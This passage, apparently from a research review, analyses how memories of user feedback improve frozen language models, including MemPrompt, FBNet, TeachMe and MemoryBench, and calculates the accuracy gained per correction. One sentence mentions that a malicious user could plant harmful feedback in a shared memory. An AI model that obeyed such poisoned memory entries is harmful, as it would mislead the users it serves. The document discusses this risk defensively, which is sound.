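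The growing prompt's one-point lead on the scrambles is only three questions out of 300, which is not a meaningful difference. The researchers ran the word tasks at a temperature of 0.7, which makes GPT-3's answers vary from run to run. On the ethical questions, accuracy at this temperature varied by as much as 10 points between runs, so they set the temperature to zero there. They don't report how much accuracy varied on the word tasks. The rise from 0.37 to 0.98 is far too large to be noise, but small differences between rows of the table could easily be noise.

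The scores measure only whether GPT-3 named the task correctly. The researchers did not score the answers separately, but they say that GPT-3 almost always answered correctly once it had understood the task. Their published samples are mostly consistent with this. Of ten questions that GPT-3 got wrong without a memory, it answered nine acceptably with a memory. The exception was "said", given as a homophone of "seeder". In another error in the sample log, the program counted "the homonym for sonny is stunny" as correct.

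The scoring was also rather harsh on GPT-3 without a memory. Asked to "expand on" the word "chaperon", it replied that "the expansion of chaperon is one who chaperons". That is a definition of sorts, but it counted as a misunderstanding because it didn't begin with "the definition of" or another expected phrase. The scramble clarifications also taught GPT-3 the researchers' own label for one of the puzzles, "anagram 2", which wouldn't matter to a user who only wanted the word unscrambled. The benefit to a real user would therefore have been smaller than the rise in scores, though probably still large.

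### Results on ethical situations

The ethical questions come from a dataset for Delphi, a model that makes moral judgements. GPT-3 had to write what each situation was about and then judge it. Over 1,000 test questions, the memory raised the share of correct judgements from 48.3% to 60.0% with category feedback, and from 34.4% to 45.2% with free-form feedback. It removed 23% and 16% of the errors respectively, compared with 97% on the lexical questions. Madaan and colleagues did not report results for a growing prompt on these questions.

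A related system by Tandon and colleagues shows a similar contrast. Feedback improved results by up to 30 points on the output being repaired, but by only up to 7 on unseen examples.

Without a memory, accuracy levelled off after about 200 questions, but with one it was still improving later in the run, and it improved faster when the simulated user commented more often. The questions retrieved from memory also became more relevant. At question 12, the closest match to a query about being harassed by a dirty person concerned foul language. By question 230, a query about needing a hug retrieved one about cuddling with loved ones. This is expected when situations vary widely, because the memory covers them only gradually.

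The number of corrections that produced these gains can't be estimated well, because the paper gives neither the number of comments nor the final size of the memory. Counting GPT-3's wrong judgements wouldn't give the number either, since the user commented on its interpretation, which could be wrong even when the judgement was right. With 1,000 questions and low accuracy throughout, there were probably hundreds of corrections when the user always commented. The gain per correction would then be a few hundredths of a point, close to that in the clinical study and far below that in the lexical tasks.

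Correcting the interpretation also improved answers less on the ethical questions than on the word tasks. Understanding the question and answering it correctly were almost perfectly correlated on the word tasks, but the correlation was only 0.36 on the ethical questions. Some of the remaining errors are matters of taste. For example, GPT-3 judged teaching your child a musical instrument "good", while the dataset's answer was "okay".

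The researchers examined a random sample of free-form questions on which GPT-3's interpretation differed from the reference. About 30% of these interpretations were correct but worded differently, such as "telling a spouse your true feelings" where the reference had "loving your partner". In another 50%, GPT-3 focused on an unimportant detail or got the meaning entirely wrong. One person described forgetting simple spellings and bumping into things, and GPT-3 took the question to be about suicide, while the reference was about seeking medical attention. Two of the fixed examples in the prompt mention self-harm, which may have contributed to this error. Bad retrieval accounted for 30% of the errors in this second group. A further 18% of the sample were retrieval failures, in which the memory returned something irrelevant.

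Excluding rewordings, which are hardly errors, retrieval failures caused about half of the misunderstandings. GPT-3 made the other half when retrieval was not at fault. In the terms of the coverage model, both the retriever and GPT-3's use of the retrieved feedback were weak, so more corrections alone would have left many errors in place.

### Guessing the feedback before searching for it

The researchers addressed bad retrieval with *GUD-IR* (generated understanding for explainable information retrieval), the method mentioned earlier. It is meant for cases like the false time sheet and the lie to one's parents, which an ordinary retriever can't match by comparing situations. A trained text-generating model f, such as Google's T5, turns the situation x into a rough guess at the feedback, f(x). A standard search then finds the stored correction fbⱼ with the smallest distance |f(x) − fbⱼ|.

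The guess may be too rough to give to GPT-3 directly, but it only has to be closer to the right correction than to the others. Because the guess is in plain words, a developer can also read it to see why a search went wrong.

On the free-form ethical questions, GPT-3 scored 34.4% with no memory, 38.5% with a memory and the ordinary retriever, and 45.2% with GUD-IR. Better matching added 6.7 points, more than the 4.1 from adding the memory. This strongly suggests that the memory already held many useful corrections that the ordinary retriever couldn't find.

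However, the guessing model needs training on situations paired with the right feedback, and the paper's description of GUD-IR also allows the searchable corrections to come from the training data. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowledge that no user supplied after release. Testing GPT-3 with the raw guess and no memory would have shown how much. Training the guessing model also makes GUD-IR a hybrid, since GPT-3's weights stay fixed while a smaller model learns from feedback.

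### Do similar queries need the same feedback?

MemPrompt rests on an assumption that Madaan and colleagues write as

xᵢ ~ xⱼ ⇔ fbᵢ ~ fbⱼ

Two queries should have interchangeable feedback if and only if they lead to similar errors. But the error isn't known in advance, so a retriever has to use the query alone (or, with GUD-IR, a guess made from the query) and relies on similar queries leading to similar errors.

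When asked "What is like confine?" and "What is like pneumatic?", GPT-3 without a memory interpreted both as requests for homophones and answered "confined" and "hydraulic". With feedback from the memory, it gave the synonyms "restrain" and "airy". The mistake doesn't depend on the word being asked about, so one clarification of "like" works for both questions and for any other word in the same position.

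The assumption fails in one example, where a man looked up his high-school ex-girlfriend on Instagram and felt great because she was less pretty than before. The retriever found earlier feedback saying the question was about looking at someone's social media, with the answer "good". The reference interpretation was judging people by their physical attributes, with the answer "bad". Both situations involve looking at someone's social media, but the moral judgment depends on why the man felt great, which takes up only a few words at the end. A higher similarity threshold might have blocked this match, but it would also have blocked good matches between situations with little wording in common.

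Even the lexical result depends on having one user with settled habits. Madaan and colleagues point out that someone who asks for a word similar to "ring" could mean similar in meaning or in sound. Two people could type the same question and need opposite corrections, so the system would have to identify who was asking, because it could not choose the right correction by comparing questions alone.

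### Users who mix languages

Two appendices apply the method to other kinds of question. In one, the simulated user mixes English with Hindi or Punjabi, as in "< foot > ka vilom kya hai ?", which asks for the opposite of "foot". When GPT-3 misinterprets a question, the user explains the phrase in English, and GPT-3 then answers later questions with the same phrase correctly. The researchers plot large gains but give no table of scores or count of corrections.

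Retrieval used Levenshtein distance, the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. It needs no training data, which suits languages with few resources, but it ignores meaning. "Ka ulta kya hai" also asks for an opposite, while "ka arth kya hai" asks for a meaning. The distance from "ulta" to "arth" is 3, but to "vilom", another word for "opposite", it is 4, so a question about opposites can retrieve a correction about meanings. Once the user has explained each phrase, retrieval finds the exact match and avoids this error. The method therefore needs feedback on each phrase separately, even when two phrases mean the same thing.

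### Questions of fact

The other appendix covers questions with nothing to misinterpret, such as which language people speak in Canada. Here the simulated user is an expert who supplies the right answer whenever GPT-3 is wrong, and the system stores the question with that answer. The prompt for each new question contains 16 examples, of which eight are fixed and eight are the stored questions most similar to the new one.

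Accuracy rose as the memory grew, although Madaan and colleagues show this only in a plot. They also give the number of test questions as 2,032 in one place and 3,000 in another, so the accuracy gained per correction cannot be calculated reliably.

Their examples raise doubt about what the memory contributed. Early in the run, the memory returned a question about what St Augustine did when GPT-3 was asked about Harper Lee's high school. Three-quarters of the way through, it returned similar questions about John Mayer, John Stockton and Otto Frank when GPT-3 was asked where John Steinbeck went to college. These were much more relevant, but none contained the name of Steinbeck's college. The retrieved pairs can show GPT-3 what sort of answer fits, but the fact still has to come from the weights. Chlon and Huang would call this prior repair.

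Similar examples might have helped just as much even if GPT-3 had answered them correctly the first time. In a separate test on the ethical questions, the researchers also used an existing method called KATE to choose the prompt's solved examples by their similarity to the query, and reported a consistent 10% improvement on top of MemPrompt's. For the factual questions, they report no control that retrieves similar questions regardless of whether GPT-3 had got them wrong, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from remembering errors.

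### Beyond one honest user

Each of these experiments had one user at a time, whose feedback was always sincere and correct. Madaan and colleagues expected neither condition to hold in practice. They suggested that a shared memory might group users into communities with similar habits, and that another component could combine several old corrections into one that suits the new query. They also warned that a malicious user could plant harmful feedback. Developers now plan for this. LangChain's *MEMORY_SYSTEM_PROMPT*, a set of instructions for AI agents, for example, includes an instruction to learn from user feedback and a warning that saved notes may be wrong or written by someone else.

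The researchers intended the memory to supplement retraining, not replace it. It would keep the model from repeating mistakes between rounds of retraining, which might be a week or several months apart, and the feedback it collected would then help fine-tune the next version. They did not test fine-tuning on this feedback, so their results can't show whether the same corrections would have helped more if the model had been trained on them.

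## Experiments on repairing outputs and correcting facts

MemPrompt adds feedback to a question before the frozen model answers it. In the same period, the Allen Institute for AI produced FBNet, which uses feedback to repair the model's output, and TeachMe, which stores feedback as facts for the model to reason from. Both ran on T5 models with about 11 billion weights, so their scores are as outdated as GPT-3's. But both teams sorted a sample of failures by cause, which helps show whether the memory, the retriever or the model caused them.

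### FBNet: from general advice to a specific edit

FBNet turned the feedback "Get in a car before driving" into a change to a plan. Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) first described it in *Improving scripts with a memory of natural feedback*, which they later expanded into *Learning to Repair*. Its frozen model takes a goal and writes a *script*, a graph whose nodes are events and whose edges show their order. The researchers inspected 30 scripts and found about two mistakes in each, such as writing on a piece of paper before finding it, although the scripts look fine at first glance.

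To repair a new script, the retriever searches the memory for the most similar faulty script. If the similarity is at least 0.9, the same threshold as in MemPrompt's word tasks, FBNet retrieves a user's remark about that old script. The key is therefore the model's faulty output, whereas MemPrompt's key is the user's question. The corrector, a second T5 model, takes the new script and the old remark as input and generates one edit. The edit can insert an event, remove one or change the order of two, and it must specify where. Ordinary code then applies the edit to the graph.

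In one example, the goal is to do yoga in the morning, and the script goes straight from setting an alarm to getting out of bed. The user comments, "People don't leave their alarms ringing all day." From this, the corrector has to infer that a step is missing, what the step is and where it belongs. It inserts "wake up and turn off alarm" before "get out of bed".

The remarks came from crowdworkers, whose work the same team released as *Interscript* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 8,466 entries. For each mistake, workers gave both direct instructions and explanations. When a script told people to put on a shirt and then iron it, the direct instruction was to remove the step "put the shirt on". The explanation, worded for a five-year-old, was that a hot iron on the clothes you're wearing will burn you. FBNet used only these more general explanations, with 843 examples for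 training the corrector and 545 for testing it.

The main score counts an edit as right only if it exactly matches the reference edit:

| Test | No feedback | Recalled feedback | The right feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 545 test scripts, exact edit | 3.5% | not tested | 38.6% |
| 72 altered scripts, exact edit | 6.9% | 16.7% | 22.2% |
| 72 altered scripts, right type of edit | 34.7% | 56.9% | 72.2% |
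| 72 altered scripts, right location | 15.3% | 20.9% | 27.8% |

The first row involves no memory. The corrector receives the remark that a worker wrote about that script, and it is compared with a corrector trained on the same repairs without remarks. The rise from 3.5% to 38.6% shows that the corrector can follow advice, but exact matching understates both figures. Tandon and colleagues examined 50 edits that had failed to match and judged 52% of them acceptable, either as the same fix in different words or as another valid fix. Since 61.4% of all edits failed to match, that adds about 32 points and puts the real success rate near 70%. Exact matching is also unfair to the corrector without remarks, because if a script has two mistakes and the worker commented on one, fixing the other scores zero.

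The strict scoring lowered results most for missing steps. The corrector detected that a step was missing in 65.5% of these cases but matched the reference edit in only 2.8%, because it had to generate the step in the reference's exact wording. It matched the reference edit in 63% of cases with wrong steps, which it only had to find and delete.

### Recalling advice about another script

To test the memory, the researchers made 72 new scripts by altering ones from the test set. About a fifth of the alterations swapped words, such as "carton" for "box". The rest were analogies, such as changing lifting blinds to opening an oven door, chosen so that the original repair still applied. The researchers mixed the new scripts at random with the originals and ran them through FBNet one by one, adding the workers' feedback to the memory as they went.

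With recalled feedback, exact repairs rose from 6.9% to 16.7%, or from 5 scripts to 12. The abstract of *Learning to Repair* reports the gain of up to 7 points mentioned earlier, but the results table shows a gain of almost 10. The abstract's 7 may be the number of additional scripts repaired. With so few scripts, some of the gain could be luck.

These 72 scripts were also unusually favourable to a memory, because each had a closely related script in the stream. If the memory needed only one correction from each related script, the gain was about 9.8/72, or 0.14 points per correction. Counting feedback on all 617 scripts in the stream would lower it to about 9.8/617, or 0.016 points. Neither figure would apply to ordinary use, where many errors have no related example.

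FBNet had more trouble applying remarks than retrieving them. It found a relevant remark 80% of the time, and supplying the right remark every time raised the number of exact repairs only from 12 to 16. The other 56 scripts still failed, although requiring an exact match overstates the failures. The corrector was better at identifying the kind of edit needed than at finding where to make it. For one script about buying a ticket, three differently worded remarks about learning the price before paying produced the right edit, but a fourth led the corrector to reorder the wrong steps.

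A remark about a different situation can still help if its principle carries over. One script had a student lock the school door on leaving, and the closest remark in memory was that hotel guests needn't lock up because the staff will. The corrector applied such loosely related remarks successfully about 70% of the time. With irrelevant remarks, exact repairs fell to 3%, no better than with no feedback. The threshold of 0.9 is meant to keep irrelevant remarks out. Every script in the experiment contained an error, so the results can't show how much irrelevant remarks would harm a good script.

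### Does a trained corrector count as retraining?

Tandon and colleagues present FBNet as a way to fix errors without retraining. The script generator never changes, and a new remark takes effect immediately. However, they had to train the corrector, a model of the same size as the generator, on 843 human corrections. Workers earned $15 an hour and took an average of two minutes per script, so the corrections cost only about $400. But someone has to collect new corrections for each task, which the researchers expected to be difficult in specialised fields such as database queries. They also didn't fine-tune the generator on the same corrections, so the paper doesn't show whether training a separate corrector was the better use of them.

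*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes an earlier design by Welleck and colleagues in which a separate corrector repeatedly improves a generator's drafts. When they attached the corrector to a larger generator than the one it was trained for, it worked about as well as a corrector trained for the larger one. A developer might therefore be able to upgrade the frozen model and keep the corrector.

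Newer correctors can be much smaller but may need far more data. The module in *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* adds 34 million weights to a frozen Gemma model with 4.65 billion. It reads the model's final internal state and adjusts the scores of possible next words. It was trained on 83,400 pairs of questions and correct answers, about a hundred times as many as FBNet. A second stage trained it to prefer the correct answer to the frozen model's wrong one. As with fine-tuning, a new correction has no effect until the next training run.

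Current models may not need a trained corrector. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, gave frozen models navigation and block-moving puzzles. The model wrote out its reasoning in small steps, and a checking program found the first illegal move and added one line to the prompt with the right answer for that step, for example that the only legal moves from cell (3,4) are north and south. On an 8-by-8 grid with two rooms, corrections from 60 training problems totaled about 2,000 characters and raised DeepSeek V3's share of legal plans from 40% to 89%. Prompting it with ten times as much text from complete solutions to similar problems produced only 21% legal plans.

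Each training problem could add at most two corrections, so the gain was at least 49/120, or 0.4 points per correction. That is high, but the grid has only 64 cells and the problems differ only in where the route starts and ends, so there was little to learn, as with MemPrompt's 15 phrasings. The gain per correction was lower on harder puzzles. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, the share of legal plans rose from 19% to 46%, but the share of puzzles solved rose only from 13% to 20%. The model can learn from a correction that a push is legal without learning that the box will be stuck three moves later.

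The checking program also located the mistake, which was the hardest part of the task for FBNet's corrector. A user's general remark rarely identifies where the mistake is.

### TeachMe: facts the model must consider

The other system, TeachMe, comes from *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022). It answers multiple-choice science questions and shows its reasons, so that a user can find the false belief behind a wrong answer. Here, the model "believes" a statement if it answers yes when asked whether the statement is true.

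TeachMe first turns each answer option into a statement, such as "A magnet can attract a penny." The model then generates a short *entailment proof*, a set of premises from which the statement should follow. It checks whether it rates each premise as true and whether the conclusion follows, then scores the proof. TeachMe chooses the answer whose proof scores highest. The model can make mistakes in both the premises and the checks, so these are not mathematical proofs.

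In the penny example, TeachMe first gives the explanation that magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe's next explanation contains a second false belief, that magnets attract copper. After the user rejects that too, TeachMe answers correctly. It stores both corrections in memory and can use the one about magnets and copper when someone later asks about a copper pan.

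TeachMe retrieves up to five facts for each question using BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rarer words. It adds these facts to the model's input. For each answer option, it also makes the model generate one proof that begins with each fact and one whose opening the model chooses freely. With four options and five facts, this gives 4 × (5 + 1) = 24 candidate proofs.

The system has no similarity threshold to keep out irrelevant facts, so it relies on the checks on its proofs to reject them. These checks can also reject a good fact, even though stored facts are supposed to override the model's beliefs. For a question about what a plant needs to benefit from rain, the system retrieved the right fact, that xylem carries water from the roots to the leaves, and built a valid proof from it. But the checker scored the fact itself at 0.045 on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true),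 and the system chose the answer "dirt", which had a worse proof.

### Return per correction

For most of their experiments, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues used a simulated user. It went through a set of training questions and, whenever TeachMe answered one wrongly, added the dataset's "core fact" for that question to the memory. They then froze the memory and tested TeachMe on new questions.

On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.0%. On QuaRTz, which asks how one quantity affects another, it rose from 73.6% to 75.9%. TeachMe answered about 30% of the training questions wrongly, according to the results section (the abstract gives 25%). The approximate returns are:

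OpenBookQA: 0.30 × 4,957 ≈ 1,490 corrections, and (27.4 − 23.0) / 1,490 ≈ 0.003 points per correction

QuaRTz: 0.30 × 1,348 ≈ 400 corrections, and (26.4 − 24.1) / 400 ≈ 0.006 points per correction

So it took roughly 340 corrections to gain one percentage point on OpenBookQA and 175 on QuaRTz. At the two minutes that FBNet's workers spent per script, gaining a point on OpenBookQA would take about 11 hours of work. Using 25% instead of 30% would raise the returns by a fifth. Several questions share a core fact, so the memory held fewer distinct facts than corrections and the return per fact was somewhat higher, but a user would still have had to comment each time. The clinical study's return of 0.027 points per correction was about nine times that of OpenBookQA.

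The small gain is more striking because the simulated user commented on every error, was always right and supplied the fact on which the question was based. Many test questions also drew on the same facts. The researchers reasonably chose to create this overlap by reshuffling QuaRTz, which originally had none between its training and test questions.

Requiring proofs also lowered accuracy somewhat before any teaching. The same model scored 75.2% on OpenBookQA when it answered directly, so teaching TeachMe 1,490 times left it only 1.8 points more accurate than the model without proofs or memory. The proofs do give users an explanation, which the direct answers lack.

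Correcting only the errors took less annotation than covering every training question, and little accuracy was lost. When the researchers stored the core facts from all the training questions, including the roughly 70% that TeachMe had answered correctly, accuracy was only about one point higher.

### Repaired answers and broken ones

The net gain conceals a great deal of change in both directions. The researchers report that 74 of the 500 OpenBookQA test answers went from wrong to right. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points, or 22 answers, so about 52 must have gone from right to wrong. If both figures come from the same run, the whole test looked like this:

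| | Right after teaching | Wrong after teaching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before teaching | 311 | 52 | 363 |
| Wrong before teaching | 74 | 63 | 137 |
| Total | 385 | 115 | 500 |

TeachMe corrected 74 of its original errors (54%) but made 52 of its right answers wrong (14%), and these new errors made up nearly half of the errors that remained. Without them, the gain would have been 14.8 points instead of 4.4. They also make the gain statistically rather fragile. If each of the 126 changed answers had been equally likely to improve or worsen, a gap this large would still occur about one time in twenty.

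Some of the repairs were accidents too. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues examined 50 of the 74. In 28% of them, the winning proof used the core fact for that question, and in another 28% it used a different relevant fact. In 20%, the retrieved fact was only remotely connected to the question, but the rest of the proof supported the answer. The remaining 24% had spurious proofs. One supported the claim that dunes and castles can be made of the same thing with the statements that some birds and some rabbits live in forests. The researchers count the first three groups, about three-quarters of the sample, as right for the right reasons. Only the first two groups, 56% of the sample, used a user-taught fact that was clearly relevant to the question.

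A spurious proof that favours the right answer shows that the checks are weak, and weak checks can also let a wrong answer win. This probably explains many of the 52 broken answers. The model always received retrieved facts, relevant or not, and had to try to build a proof from each.

It may also explain a dip in the learning curve. Averaged over three random orders of the training questions, accuracy mostly rose as the memory grew, but it fell when the share of training questions seen went from 20% to 30%, or from about 300 corrections to about 450. The researchers suggest that TeachMe had begun to retrieve distracting facts. In the coverage model, this would be a temporary rise in H(n), the rate of collateral errors. A single dip could also be noise, since one point of accuracy is only five questions.

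### Finding the right fact

The researchers also examined 50 of the questions that TeachMe still got wrong after teaching. In 24% of them, the necessary fact wasn't in the memory. In 54%, it was there, but the search didn't return it among the top five. Bad reasoning accounted for 12%, and bad scoring, as in the xylem example, for 10%. Retrieval caused 27 of the 38 failures that weren't due to a missing fact. In a separate check, the search found the right fact for only 51% of questions, even with the best of four indexing methods.

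One question asked which of four animals is warm-blooded: a toad, a snake, a turtle or a skunk. The memory contained the fact that mammals are warm-blooded. This fact is relevant because a skunk is a mammal, but a keyword search doesn't make that connection. The system instead "proved" that toads are warm-blooded because animals are.

Keyword search was a weak choice by current standards. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) compared retrieval methods on LoCoMo, the set of questions about long dialogues mentioned earlier, with GPT-5-mini giving the answers. Accuracy averaged 57.1% with BM25 keyword search, 73.4% with vector similarity, and 77.2% when a second language model chose the best results from both. Changing the form of the stored dialogues changed accuracy by only 3 to 8 points.

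But better search doesn't fully solve the skunk problem. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tests memory systems on facts that matter to a question but don't resemble it. One agent could plan its searches, combine keywords with vectors and try up to 15 times, yet it scored only 4.8% and 7.2%. Lilies are poisonous to cats, for example, so a user's remark about a pet could matter to a question about lilies. Even searching for facts about the user that could make lilies dangerous retrieved nothing useful, because no stored fact resembled that query. GUD-IR, which guesses the feedback before searching, was designed for a similar problem.

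How a system writes its memory can also matter. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, tested four memory systems and traced each failure to storage, summarising, retrieval or reasoning. Most failures came from retrieval or from summaries that had dropped a detail. In one case, a character builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10, but the system stored only that he builds them. A user's correction that lost its condition in this way would become an overly broad rule. Storing the original text prevents this, but a system that did so performed worst on tasks that depend on retrieving several scattered facts.

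### Using the fact once it is found

In these two studies, the model usually made good use of a relevant memory. Yuan and colleagues found that it failed to do so on only 4 to 8% of questions, whatever the search method. Because better search reduces retrieval errors but leaves this rate roughly constant, these failures become a larger share of the remaining errors. With the dialogues stored as raw text, they made up about an eighth of all errors under keyword search and a third under the best search. TeachMe's 22% was also measured with keyword search, and might well have been higher with a better retriever.

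Other recent tests find that using stored memories is already a larger problem than retrieving them. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which includes cases where a stored memory conflicts with other evidence, three memory systems had retrieved the relevant memory in 61 to 62% of their errors. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) studied agents that use software tools. The agent ignored the correct, up-to-date value in 25 of the 55 hard cases where the prompt contained it, and improving retrieval barely changed that rate.

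Differences between the tasks probably account for much of this disagreement. In LoCoMo, the model has to report something from a past conversation, so the right passage, once it is in the prompt, often contains the answer. The tool-using agents had to change what they did because of a remembered value, which is closer to what a correction requires. FBNet's corrector often failed even when it was given the right remark, and so did the coding agents tested by Zhou and colleagues, which had the user's rules in their prompts. A better retriever is the obvious first improvement for stored facts like TeachMe's, but it may leave most of the errors in place for advice and standing rules.

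## Experiments with recent models that write their own notes

FBNet needed a corrector trained on 843 examples to turn general advice into a specific edit. Newer models can often do this themselves, and they can use tools, such as commands that list, read and edit files. So by 2025 and 2026, developers were letting the model manage the feedback memory. The model selects what to save, turns a remark about one answer into a general rule, merges the rule with older notes and selects which notes to read before the next task.

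*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) describes a simple version in which the memory is a folder of text files. When the model receives a comment such as "You failed to use synesthetic language in paragraph 2", it writes down a principle that could apply to other texts, such as "Prioritize synesthetic blending", and either creates a file for it or edits an existing one. Before the next task, it lists the folder, picks files by their names and reads them, so the model's own judgement replaces both the retriever and the gate. Because the choice depends on file names, the model is instructed to use general ones like "research_notes.txt".

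Other designs keep a search engine but let the model write the entries that the engine searches. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) have the model store each rule with a question that a future agent might ask when it needs the rule. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) includes a prompt for extracting rules from users' replies. The prompt tells the model to ignore small talk and to phrase each rule as something to do, not something to avoid.

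### Learning a hidden marking scheme

Gallego tested the folder of notes on 42 scenarios in five categories, mostly open-ended writing. Each category had a rubric of three to seven weighted criteria, which the model being tested couldn't see. A judge model scored each answer against the rubric and wrote feedback, so no human took part. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each did three tasks per category.

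The experiments compared notes with *self-critique*, in which the model drafts each answer, checks it against the rubric and rewrites it. Models using notes started at the level of a model without feedback, but after two rounds of feedback they matched or beat self-critique. For Claude, the only model with published costs, notes were also much cheaper, because the model reads a short file instead of writing each answer twice.

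In a longer run, Claude did 12 tasks from mixed categories in random order. On the final task of each category, it scored 0.78 with notes and 0.52 without. At most 11 comments came before the last of these tasks, so each comment added an average of at least 2.4 points on a 100-point scale. That is a very large gain per comment, but each score averages only about five answers. The comments were also unusually informative, because the judge wrote them from the same rubric it used to grade the next answer, and few real users could state their wishes so completely.

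Gallego didn't test the obvious alternative of putting the judge's unedited comments in the prompt, where a dozen would easily have fitted. The experiment therefore shows that these models can learn from written feedback, but not that turning the feedback into rules helped.

### A larger test on held-out tasks

*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger test, with less encouraging results. It combined 11 public datasets in English and Chinese, covering law, academic work and general topics. A small model, Qwen3-8B, answered the training questions, and a simulated user commented on the answers in dialogues of up to three turns. The memory systems stored these dialogues and were then tested on held-out questions.

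For open-ended tasks, Qwen3-32B simulated the user. Its comments were fairly natural, and annotators who compared them with human-written feedback on 200 tasks preferred the simulated feedback 59% of the time for overall quality. But the simulator was given the grading criteria and sometimes a reference answer, which a real user wouldn't have.

Three of the systems process what they store. A-Mem writes linked notes and updates them as new ones arrive. Mem0 extracts short memories and then adds, updates or deletes entries. MemoryOS moves material between short-, medium- and long-term stores. Ai and colleagues compared them with plain retrieval, which searches the unedited dialogues, and with the model alone. The table groups the tasks by the length of the input and the expected answer. Scores are rescaled within each dataset, and higher is better.

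| System | Long input, short answer | Short input, long answer | Long input, long answer | Short input, short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 40.9 | 75.2 | 64.2 | 73.0 |
| Plain retrieval, keywords | 45.6 | 72.6 | 63.1 | 73.3 |
| Plain retrieval, vectors | 46.6 | 73.3 | 63.3 | 73.1 |
| A-Mem | 43.0 | 71.7 | 61.4 | 71.5 |
| Mem0 | too slow to test | 73.1 | 59.6 | 67.5 |
| MemoryOS | 37.1 | 74.9 | 48.8 | 74.5 |

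None of the three specialised systems consistently beat plain retrieval. Ai and colleagues point out that no memory system beat the bare model on short inputs with long answers. None beat it on long inputs with long answers either. Some of these gaps are too small to mean much because each dataset contributed at most 50 test questions.

Memory helped most clearly on tasks with long inputs and short answers, but this gain may have little to do with feedback. Several of those datasets contain questions about long earlier conversations. A memory system can look up the relevant passage, while a model without memory has only as much of the conversation as fits in its prompt.

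Law is a better test of feedback, because its datasets don't depend on stored conversations. The best method in law was a keyword search over individual messages, which scored 50.1, compared with 46.4 for the model alone. It had about 960 training dialogues, so the gain was roughly 0.004 points per dialogue. This is close to TeachMe's 0.003 on science questions, although rescaled scores and error rates aren't strictly comparable. With the larger Qwen3-32B answering, plain retrieval again had the highest average score in all three subject areas.

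Ai and colleagues also added the dialogues in batches of 100 and ran the same test after each batch. Scores fluctuated instead of rising steadily, especially in law and academic work. The paper shows these scores only in plots.

The specialised systems were also slower. MemoryOS took 15 to 21 seconds to store each case, while A-Mem and plain retrieval usually took well under half a second. Mem0 took 27 seconds per answer on tasks with long inputs and long answers, compared with 2.3 seconds for the bare model. While storing dialogue from a television series, Mem0 slowed to more than 20 minutes per entry, and the researchers stopped it after 12 hours.

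The gains may have been small because the feedback wasn't very useful. To check this, Ai and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer the same questions again with the feedback in its prompt. On academic writing, its score rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Yet in the main experiment, the bare model scored 6.9 on test questions from the same dataset without any feedback. The other two writing datasets show a similar discrepancy. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from some difference between the two set-ups, so it's hard to tell how much useful information the feedback contained for the memory systems.

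### Why advice is harder to retrieve than facts

Ai and colleagues blame the specialised systems' poor results partly on the kind of knowledge they handle. *Declarative* memory holds facts, such as what happened in a conversation, while *procedural* memory covers how to do a task, including what went well or badly last time. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes distilling facts from distilling experience. Mem0 and MemoryOS treat everything as facts, and their developers tested them mainly on questions about long conversations.

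Retrieval tends to work better for facts than for instructions about how to answer, because a question usually resembles the fact that answers it. An instruction such as "Give the conclusion first" could apply to a question about any subject, but it resembles almost none of those questions. A system that summarizes a dialogue by recording what the user asked about may also drop the user's complaint about how the model answered.

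In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a personal assistant learns how a user likes to be helped, or whether the user has to keep repeating it. They based four simulated users on characters from two television comedies and changed names and places so that models couldn't rely on knowing the shows. Each user had 14 kinds of preference, such as how much detail to give and when to ask permission, with separate settings for work and personal life. Over 99 sessions spread across four simulated months, the users reacted to what the assistant did but never named a setting.

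Most preferences came up in three sessions. At the end, the assistant had to choose the right setting for each one in a new task. The results below are averages over four models, including GPT-5.6-Sol:

| Memory | Right setting chosen |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.2% |
| No memory | 49.6% |
| Retrieval of raw messages | 49.9% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% |
| MemOS | 50.0% |
| File of notes | 59.2% |

After months of reactions, three of the four memory systems did no better than an assistant with no memory. The fourth, a file of notes that a model updates and the assistant reads in full, gained 9.6 points (95% interval 3.9 to 15.6), or about 0.1 points per session. Users with this system would still have to repeat themselves often.

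The retrieval systems failed mainly because they didn't find the relevant preferences. In a sample of final tests, the prompt contained a relevant preference in 7 of 334 cases with these systems, compared with 60 of 111 with the file. For example, one user had objected to an unprompted reminder. When a similar situation arose, the raw-message search returned the reminder but not the objection, although both were stored.

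Having the whole file in the prompt caused a different problem. One user wanted to discuss personal matters one task at a time but have related topics grouped at work. The notes listed the personal preference as a general rule, and most of the models followed it at work too. When a user's preferences differed between two settings, assistants with the file got both right only 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for assistants with no memory. The file helped more when users changed their minds, which is a harder case for any store that may hold outdated notes.

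The models chose the correct setting at least 96% of the time when Li and colleagues gave them the right preference directly. But for five settings, including short replies and hidden reasoning, only about 60% of replies followed the setting even when the model had chosen correctly. One assistant, for example, chose to hide its reasoning but then gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day:". The coding agents that Zhou and colleagues tested had similar trouble.

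### Raw records or rewritten rules

The file of notes differed from the retrieval systems in both what it stored and how the assistant read it, so Li and colleagues' results can't show whether rewriting feedback as rules caused the improvement. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested rewriting more directly in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), using agents' records of past tasks instead of users' comments.

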